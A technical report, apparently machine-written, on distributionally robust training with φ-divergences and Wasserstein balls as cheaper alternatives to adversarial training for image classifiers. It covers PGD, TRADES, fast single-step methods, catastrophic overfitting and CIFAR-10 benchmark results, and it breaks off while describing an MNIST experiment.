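# Distributionally robust training with φ-divergences as a cheaper alternative to adversarial training

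## Attacks, ambiguity sets and divergences: the basic ideas

Distributionally robust training methods fit a machine-learning model so that it performs well on the worst of many nearby versions of its training data, and not only on the data as collected. One way to measure how near two probability distributions are is a φ-divergence (also called an f-divergence), which uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign. Researchers have combined the two as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, to make the model err.

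The established defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated afresh against its current version. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts it among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. But NIST notes that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data and takes a lot of computation, because every round of training needs new adversarial examples. The φ-divergence methods are designed to replace the search for those examples with an objective that is easier to compute, to soften the search, or to add to it.

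### A small change that flips an answer

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000-pixel images by multiplying each pixel's brightness (between 0 and 1) by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adding up the results. It answers "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. An image of a 7 scores +1.5. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is hard to see, so the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.002, but with 1,000 pixels the total falls by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier answers "3".

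*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general version of this arithmetic. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on each change, the weighted total can move by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same. In the paper's test, a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images attacked with a limit of 0.25 per pixel. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

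Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and cast doubt on it, finding that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of a network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear classifier is useful for explaining how small changes accumulate, but linearity is probably not the whole cause of the vulnerability in deep networks.

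Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it, is the share that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps that raise the loss. An attack may miss changes that would cause errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

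This matters for any defence that promises to need less computation. A training method can make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any more robust, and NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. The common remedy is to test with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, three of which use the model's gradients. Each attack runs on the inputs that the previous ones failed to break. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all the image classifiers without adversarial robustness fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best entry that Croce and colleagues showed for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% when the attack could change each colour value by up to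 8/255 of its range. Figures like these are meaningful only when reported with the attack and the largest allowed input change, written ρ from here on.

### Training against the worst distribution

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training data. It treats the training data as a faithful picture of what the model will meet later. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) drops that assumption. It works like a game between a learner, who picks the parameters θ, and an imagined adversary, who sees them and then picks a distribution P:

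minimize over θ the maximum over P in 𝒫 of the expected loss of θ under P.

The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains all the distributions that the learner wants to guard against, usually those within some distance of the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

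*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes two extreme choices of ambiguity set. If the set holds a single distribution, the adversary has no choice and the problem is an ordinary average. If it holds every distribution on the possible inputs, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst input. Useful sets lie between these extremes, and to build one we need a distance between distributions.

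A φ-divergence starts from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Let Q be the reference distribution, usually the training data, with probability qᵢ on point i, and let P have probability pᵢ there. Then

D(P, Q) = Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ / qᵢ).

If P and Q agree everywhere, all the ratios are 1 and the divergence is zero. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(t) = t log t − t + 1, which simplifies the sum to Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). Another common choice, φ(t) = (t − 1)², gives the χ²-divergence. Both divergences are infinite if P puts any probability where Q has none. Some other φ-divergences stay finite there, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the DRO literature often adds a condition to exclude such distributions. Under either restriction, the adversary can change how much each existing data point counts but cannot add new ones.

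The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan turns one pile into the other by specifying how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the plan that makes this average smallest. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the longest distance any of the sand travels under the plan that makes this longest distance smallest. It matches an attacker who may change each input by at most ρ. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) states that adversarial training is exactly DRO over an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ.

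### Three points on a line

Suppose three data points lie at positions 0, 1 and 2, with weight 1/3 each, and the loss at position x is x. The average loss is 1.

Suppose the adversary can choose any distribution in a KL ball of radius δ = 0.143, meaning any distribution whose KL divergence from the data is at most 0.143. The worst one has weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which raises the expected loss to 10/7, or about 1.43. A larger radius lets the adversary shift more weight to the point with loss 2. Once δ reaches log 3, about 1.10, that point can carry all the weight, and the expected loss reaches 2, its maximum for any radius.

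If the adversary instead has an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5, the weights stay the same and every point moves half a unit to the right, to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, for an expected loss of 1.5. The difference between the two balls is clearer if the loss has a spike, jumping to 10 between 2.35 and 2.45. No data point lies there, so the KL ball gives the same answers as before. In the Wasserstein ball, the point at 2 moves to 2.4 and the expected loss becomes (0.5 + 1.5 + 10)/3 = 4.

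| Ambiguity set | Expected loss without the spike | Expected loss with the spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data only | 1 | 1 |
| KL ball, δ = 0.143 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| KL ball, δ = 1.10 or more | 2 | 2 |
| ∞-Wasserstein ball, radius 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The spike is a simple adversarial example, a bad answer close to a good data point, at a place where there are no data. A divergence ball around the training data contains no distribution that puts any probability there. Moving all three points by a thousandth of a unit gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 and an infinite KL divergence.

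But the Wasserstein ball also leaves out some distributions that the KL ball contains. Changing the weights to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 requires moving some of the weight a full unit along the line, so an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 excludes that distribution. The KL divergence doesn't depend on the distances between the points, so the same change of weights would have the same divergence if the third point were at position 2,000.

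### A radius or a penalty

The balls above are hard constraints: inside the radius the adversary may do anything at no cost, and outside it nothing. The alternative is a penalty. The adversary may then choose any distribution, but pays for the distance:

maximize over P the expected loss under P, minus η times D(P, Q).

A larger radius δ makes the adversary stronger, while a larger penalty strength η makes it weaker. For the KL divergence, the penalized maximum has a closed form, which is η times the log of the average of exp(loss/η). This report calls it the log-mean-exp objective. It is smooth and lies between the average loss and the largest loss, approaching the average as η grows and the largest as η shrinks to zero. On the three points without the spike, η = 1.44 gives the same weights as the radius of 0.143, namely 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The objective is then 1.22, which is the expected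 loss of 1.43 minus a penalty of 0.21.

For a fixed set of losses, one can therefore usually replace a radius with a matching penalty. During training the losses change, and the two stop matching. If all three losses halve, a radius of 0.143 still produces weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but the penalty of 1.44 now produces about 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, a milder adversary. With a fixed penalty, the adversary keeps weakening as the model improves, unless one retunes η.

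A method can also combine a hard limit with a penalty. Wang and colleagues set a hard limit ρ on how far each input may move, and add a penalty, η times a φ-divergence, on how sharply the adversary's distribution concentrates within that limit.

### Counting the cost

A forward pass runs a batch of inputs through the network and computes their losses. A backward pass then computes the gradients of those losses with respect to the parameters, to train the model, or the inputs, to attack it. We measure training compute as the number of forward-and-backward passes per parameter update. Ordinary training needs one, while training against an attack that takes ten gradient steps on each input needs eleven: ten for the attack and one for the update.

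Two methods with the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. The steps of an attack have to run one after another, since each begins where the last one ended. A method that tries ten random changes to each input can run them in parallel if the hardware has the capacity, so its ten passes may take much less time than a ten-step attack. This report therefore gives wall-clock time next to the count of passes when a paper reports it, although times from different machines are not comparable.

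### Three uses of a divergence

Using a φ-divergence for robustness often means quite different things in different papers. The difference lies in the reference distribution, which is what the adversary is allowed to reweight.

One use is to reweight clean data. The reference distribution is the training set, and the adversary raises the weight of the examples with high loss, as in the KL ball example with three points. This takes little extra computation because the forward pass already computes the losses. Its weakness as a defence against attacks is that the objective contains only the losses of unaltered inputs, so the spike at 2.4 does not affect it.

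Another way is to smooth the search around each input. The reference distribution spreads each training input evenly over all its allowed changes, and the divergence controls how far the adversary may concentrate on the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues use this approach. In the example, the point at 2 becomes an even spread from 1.5 to 2.5, and the spike covers a tenth of it. Adversarial training would assign this point its worst loss, 10. A plain average over the spread gives 2.76, and the log-mean-exp objective with η = 1 gives 7.70. The spike now affects the objective, which random sampling can estimate without a search.

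It is less clear how well that carries over to images, because an image has thousands of dimensions and the harmful changes may fill far less than a tenth of the allowed region. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the extreme case by training a network on uniform random noise, with no extra weight on harmful changes. It misclassified 90.4% of the adversarial examples from a one-step attack, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of network after adversarial training. A smoothed objective therefore has to give harmful changes much more weight than a plain average does, but the smaller η is, the more samples it takes to estimate the objective well.

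The remaining use is to reweight adversarial examples. An attack first moves the inputs, and the divergence-based reweighting is then applied to the moved points. In the example, the attack moves the three points to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.4, with an average loss of 4, and shifting the weights to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 raises the expected loss to 6.2. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) introduced ARMOR, a method that combines the movement and the reweighting in a single distance. Since the attack still has to run, this approach takes no less computation than adversarial training, so it is only worth using if it improves accuracy or robustness for about the same number of passes.

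## Standard adversarial training: what it achieves and what it costs

The objective of adversarial training is to

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ρ of x.

Here y is the correct label of the input x, and x′ is the altered input. The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Most work on CIFAR-10 sets ρ to 8/255 per colour value. The outer minimization is ordinary training. The inner maximization is the computationally demanding part, and because no known general method solves it exactly for neural networks, training uses an attack to approximate the solution.

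### PGD training, step by step

Madry and colleagues built PGD into training in 2018. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Add a random amount between −ρ and ρ to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Bring any value that is now more than ρ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range for an image.
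5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps in total, then update θ using the loss on the altered images.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes ten attack steps as common practice and uses steps of 2/255. Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the attack may change it by at most 8, so the allowed range is 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, where it stays. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point.

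The fast gradient sign method (FGSM; Goodfellow et al., 2014) takes a single step of size ρ. For the linear classifier with 1,000 pixels, that step gives the worst allowed change because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so FGSM underestimates how vulnerable the model is, as Durgule (2026) notes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. Attacks used for testing are usually stronger than those used for training. Durgule, for example, runs 20 steps from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

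Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust, a problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a network during ten-step PGD training and finds that its robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly. Common remedies are to keep the best checkpoint or to average the weights over the course of training, and weight averaging matters a lot for fair comparisons.

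### TRADES and its KL term

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, write it as

cross-entropy of p(x) with the label y, plus λ times KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x. The first part rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes any change in the prediction under attack, and the attack searches for the x′ that makes this second part largest. It starts from a tiny random change, because at x′ = x the KL term is zero and so is its gradient.

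Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked image. The PGD training loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.11 + 0.23λ, or 0.33 for λ = 1 and 1.24 for λ = 5. Wu, Gao and colleagues show that with two classes and λ = 1, the TRADES loss is never above the PGD loss, and argue that this makes TRADES easier to optimize.

The KL term in TRADES compares two predicted distributions over the possible labels of a single image. It does not define an ambiguity set, so TRADES is not a φ-divergence method. In training with a KL ball, by contrast, the adversary picks a distribution over data points. TRADES gives every training image the same weight, and its adversary still runs PGD to find an x′ within ρ of x, so it saves no computation.

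The weight λ, which many papers call β, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Wu, Gao and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped improving once λ passed 9, while clean accuracy kept falling. The best value depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising λ from 2 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy was highest at λ = 3.

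TRADES is not reliably better than plain PGD training either. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) ran both on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds and two sizes of WideResNet, a family of convolutional networks. On the smaller network, PGD training reached 48.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 46.99%. On the larger one, TRADES did better, with 48.16% to PGD training's 44.56%.

### The cost of an attack step

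Measured in passes, an update with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary update, which is twice as much for FGSM and eleven times as much for ten-step PGD. This slightly overstates the attack's compute, because an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, while an update needs it for the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues count one unit for a forward pass, two for an attack step and three for an ordinary update. Ten attack steps then take 20 units. TRADES adds one for the clean prediction and six for its two-part loss, for a total of 27, or nine times ordinary training. The other operation counts below use the same units.

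| Training method | Passes per update | Cost in arithmetic operations, relative to ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1.7 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 5.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 7.7 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | about 12 | 9 |

Measured times fit these estimates fairly well. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin vision transformer on Caltech256 images. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours on one GPU, and fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.50 hours, about six times as long. When they trained only the final layer, the times were 0.71 and 11.98 hours, so PGD took almost 17 times as long. Training fewer parameters makes each update faster, but the attack still has to compute gradients through the whole network.

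### Cheaper versions and their sudden collapse

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains on each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass supplies both the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the next attack step, and the change to the images carries over. Training goes through the dataset fewer times to make up for the repeats. Single-step training uses FGSM as its attack, and in 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that a random start could make it work when training from scratch.

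Single-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. The model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data. It still classified the FGSM examples correctly, so the failure did not show up in the training metrics.

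Pan then repeated the run and saved the model every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions in which FGSM and PGD pushed the image fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The FGSM step had become harmless, and the model was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so a test that weak would not have revealed the failure.

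Training doesn't correct the collapse because the loss has almost no gradient in the direction that would restore robustness. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed model, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. He tested this on a stronger single-step method that also penalizes differences between the clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four with them. Because the sample is so small, the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53% by Pan's calculation.

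The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18. Except for Pan's method, the figures come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which ran all the methods under one protocol. NuAT and LIET are two of the stronger single-step methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34 | 21.76 |
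| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 |

The FGSM row overstates how well the method works, because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score, which can come from before a collapse. In the two PGD rows, averaging the weights adds about six points on CIFAR-10 and takes hardly any computation. Without averaging, PGD training does no better than free training. If a new method beats only plain PGD, its lead may therefore come from a better training recipe.

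The best single-step methods also train much faster than PGD. In *FastAT Benchmark*, PGD with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds on CIFAR-10. LIET, NuAT and one other single-step method came close to its accuracy in a third to half of that time. Pan reports about two hours for PGD, 1.05 hours for his method, and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest methods with two passes.

Single-step training is still unreliable on new problems. NuAT does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on CIFAR-100. Results for FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of more than five points across CIFAR-10 runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM variant with a noisy start and a consistency term still collapsed partway through a CIFAR-10 run.

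### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

Single-step training is much less likely to collapse when the model starts out robust. Zhao and Bagchi took a Swin transformer and a standard vision transformer, both adversarially trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on five smaller image sets. They compared single-step FGSM with seven-step PGD, using four fine-tuning methods that ranged from updating the whole network to updating only the last layer. FGSM never collapsed at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or 8/255.

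| Model and limit | Change in robust accuracy with FGSM (points) | Change in clean accuracy with FGSM (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swin, 4/255 | −0.39 | +0.35 |
| Swin, 8/255 | −1.39 | +1.21 |
| Standard vision transformer, 8/255 | −1.85 | +1.27 |

These figures are averages over the datasets and fine-tuning methods, with robustness tested using ten-step PGD. FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD, as expected from its two passes against PGD's eight. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the Swin model took 195 minutes with FGSM and 792 with PGD. The loss of robustness on that dataset was larger than average, at 2.08 points for Swin and 2.51 for the other transformer.

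Zhao and Bagchi ran AutoAttack on two of the five datasets, using 1,000 images from each. At 8/255, the Swin models trained with FGSM and PGD averaged 25.9% and 26.4% on dog photographs, and 41.1% and 41.5% on flowers. So the weaker PGD test doesn't explain the small gap between the two training methods, at least on these two datasets.

The compute savings depend on starting from a model that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, its accuracy under PGD ended near zero. Fine-tuning the whole Swin network with FGSM also caused catastrophic overfitting at 16/255. Training only the last layer stayed stable up to 32/255, probably because it leaves the robust features unchanged.

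### The best results on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how much standard adversarial training has improved. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for the TRADES model, which used 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| PGD training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
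| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Best entry from 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The 2024 model was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. It was trained with the usual ten PGD steps and TRADES loss, but its network is larger, with 366 million parameters, and it used far more data. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, while this model trained on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million synthetic images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the same group's count, ordinary training of that network on the same samples would have taken about a ninth as many. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) again combines ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss and up to 50 million synthetic images.

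At least one result outside the leaderboard is higher. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images with a large vision transformer, also using ten-step TRADES and synthetic images. They trained for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 updates per second on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. If an epoch means the usual 50,000 images, training took about 43 hours and again used 500 million samples.

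Scores above those in the table need a closer look. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, including attacks designed for a particular defence. The second entry on the list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under such an attack. Ye and colleagues report 76.11% for a small WideResNet that adds random noise to each input, using a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models. When they switched the noise off at test time, accuracy under attack fell to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of the network they started from. Much of the gain seems to depend on the noise making the attack harder to carry out, so the 76.11% isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table.

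More computation alone is unlikely to make models fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what their best model used. Three members of the team also classified the attacked images that had fooled the model. Their results imply an average human accuracy of about 90%, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that its label no longer fits. This figure is rough because it relies on three testers from one team, but it agrees with the scaling laws. Even if adversarial training keeps improving, the computation spent searching for adversarial examples is a reason to look for objectives that need less.

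### The loss of clean accuracy

The top robust model on the leaderboard is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model. This gap understates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the robust model is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of RobustBench models and ordinary models on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the 98 robust models with a perturbation limit of 8/255 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. The average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, and 7.9 points for the 41 robust models with an exact architecture match. The gap for exact matches was wider on CIFAR-100, at 14.0 points. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4/255, the gap was 8.5 points.

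The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 were 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, a smaller gap than the average for robust models. But many of them also used extra data, so the gap reflects both the harm from adversarial training and the benefit of more images. Isolating the harm would require training the same network on the same data with and without the attack.

### What a cheaper objective has to beat

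A surrogate for the worst-case search should be compared with both full PGD training with averaged weights and the best of the faster versions, which on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 reaches about 50% under AutoAttack in a third to half of the time. For example, a new objective that needed five passes per update and reached 47% would be worse than LIET, which is more robust and needs fewer passes. A paper could still present it as an improvement in both speed and robustness by comparing it with ten-step PGD, which needs more computation, and with PGD without weight averaging, which is less robust.

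A convincing comparison therefore uses the same network, data and weight averaging for every method, and tests them all with AutoAttack. It also needs several seeds, because single-step training may work in one run and collapse in the next. A surrogate objective that takes somewhat longer than FGSM could still be the better choice if it never collapses, or if it works at perturbation limits such as 16/255, where a single step approximates the worst case poorly.

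## Training against a Wasserstein ball, and why it is expensive

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each input separately, whereas training against a Wasserstein ball searches for a harmful distribution. That distribution can spread probability over infinitely many points, but a duality result reduces the problem to a separate search at each data point. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this result and worked out when the search at each point is easy.

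### From distributions to single data points

Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving a unit of probability from input x to input x′. Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared distance, and they set the cost of changing a label to infinity. A distribution P belongs to the ball of budget B if some transport plan turns the data into P at an average cost of at most B. With the squared distance, this is a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius √B, so the root-mean-square distance moved is at most √B.

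Take any P in the ball, together with its transport plan, and write L(x′) for the loss at x′. For any λ ≥ 0, subtracting and adding λ times the cost gives

expected loss under P = average of [L(x′) − λc(x, x′)] + λ times the average of c(x, x′).

The last term is at most λB. For a given x, the bracket is at most its maximum over all x′. Therefore

expected loss under P ≤ λB + average over the data of the maximum over x′ of [L(x′) − λc(x, x′)].

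This inequality holds for every P in the ball and every λ, so the worst expected loss is at most the smallest value that the right-hand side takes as λ varies. Sinha and colleagues prove that the two are equal when the loss and the cost are continuous. The search over distributions has become one maximization per data point and a minimization over a single number, λ, which is the price the adversary pays for transport. (It has nothing to do with the weight λ in TRADES.)

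For the three points at 0, 1 and 2 with loss x, let the cost be the squared distance and the budget 0.25. Moving a point 1/(2λ) to the right attains its inner maximum, x + 1/(4λ). The right-hand side is then λ/4 + 1 + 1/(4λ). It is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 1.5 and every point moves half a unit.

The Wasserstein dual takes more computation than the log-mean-exp objective, almost entirely because it requires a maximum over all the positions each data point could move to. The log-mean-exp objective uses only the losses at the data points.

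### The ∞-Wasserstein ball gives adversarial training

An ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the data distribution contains every distribution that can be reached by moving probability mass a distance of at most ρ. To maximize the expected loss, the adversary moves each data point to the position within ρ where the loss is highest. The worst expected loss over the ball is therefore the average of these maxima, which is the objective of adversarial training.

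The dual also reduces to adversarial training if the transport cost c(x, x′) is zero when x′ is within ρ of x and infinite otherwise. The term λc(x, x′) is then zero for every allowed change, whatever λ is, leaving the maximum loss within ρ. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, call this the most popular choice of cost.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) compares Wasserstein balls of the same radius ρ but different order p. For finite p, the ball limits the average of the pth power of the distance each point moves, so some points can move further than ρ if others move less. Adversarial training moves every point by at most ρ, so any set of moves it allows also fits in the ball. The worst loss over the ball is therefore at least as large as the adversarial training loss, with equality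 at p = ∞.

For the loss with a spike of 10 between 2.35 and 2.45, the worst expected loss is 4 over the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 and 4.73 over the 2-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The 2-Wasserstein adversary moves the point at 2 only as far as the edge of the spike, then uses most of the budget this saves to move about a third of the weight of the point at 1 there as well.

In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) saw no theoretical connection between φ-divergence balls and adversarial training as strong as the one for Wasserstein balls.

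### Why the inner problem is hard

PGD only approximates the inner maximization, because a neural network's loss usually has many local maxima as a function of the input, and gradient steps may lead to one that is below the global maximum. Training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the model has become robust or because the attack has become worse at finding high-loss inputs, as in catastrophic overfitting.

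Computing the exact maximum is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Sinha and colleagues show this for attacks that keep each input value within a range, building on earlier work that encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as a question about a ReLU network. An exact method that was fast for all such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The proof shows only that some settings of the weights are hard, not how hard typical trained networks are.

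Training must also solve the inner maximization again for each image in every epoch, because each weight update changes the function to maximize. Training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs therefore involves five million inner maximizations.

Some simpler models can be trained without searching for the worst case. For linear classifiers with logistic or hinge loss, the worst-case loss over a suitable Wasserstein ball equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, but deep networks have no such formula.

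### Making the inner problem concave

Sinha and colleagues avoid the many peaks by penalising transport heavily. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty is λ times half the squared distance, which has a curvature of λ, so subtracting it from the loss leaves a curvature of at most L − λ. If λ is larger than L, the resulting function is strongly concave, and gradient ascent quickly approaches its single peak. With L = 3, for example, λ = 5 guarantees a single peak, while λ = 2 could leave several.

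The training procedure is:

1. Draw a training example and start the search from the unaltered input.
2. Take gradient steps that raise L(x′) − λc(x, x′).
3. Update the model using the gradient of the loss at the final x′.

In step 3 the training code can treat x′ as fixed, even though x′ depends on the model, because a small change in x′ near the peak has no first-order effect on the penalized loss. Sinha and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient training, up to an error that depends on how precisely step 2 finds the peak.

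The proof requires a smooth loss, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

A large λ also keeps the adversary close to the data. When the penalty is λ times half the squared distance, the gradient of the loss at the maximum equals λ times the displacement, so the distance moved is the gradient's length divided by λ. If the gradient's length is at most 2 and L is 10, the guarantee requires λ > 10, and no input moves further than 0.2. Lowering λ to defend against larger changes eventually breaks the concavity, and the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training.

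The guarantee also doesn't cover the usual attack on images, which limits how much any colour value can change. The squared distance for this attack depends only on the colour value that changes most, so subtracting it doesn't add downward curvature in every direction. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic algorithm for this case, without the convergence guarantee.

### What the guarantee provides

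When the inner problem is concave, the dual gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which no attack can provide. For any λ and B, the bound is λB plus the average of the inner maxima. It is tightest at the budget the adversary uses on the trained model, so one learns the certified budget only after training.

When the bound is computed on a test set, it holds for those examples without further assumptions. Extending it from the training data to the whole population adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows but also depends on the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for practical use with deep networks, and their plots of the bound leave it out. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image keeps its correct label.

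### Results on small problems

The main experiment trained a small convolutional network with ELU activations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Sinha and colleagues set λ to about 0.37, which made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared their method with ordinary training, single-step adversarial training and two multi-step versions, all at matched attack sizes. Their method and the two multi-step versions took 15 gradient steps per image.

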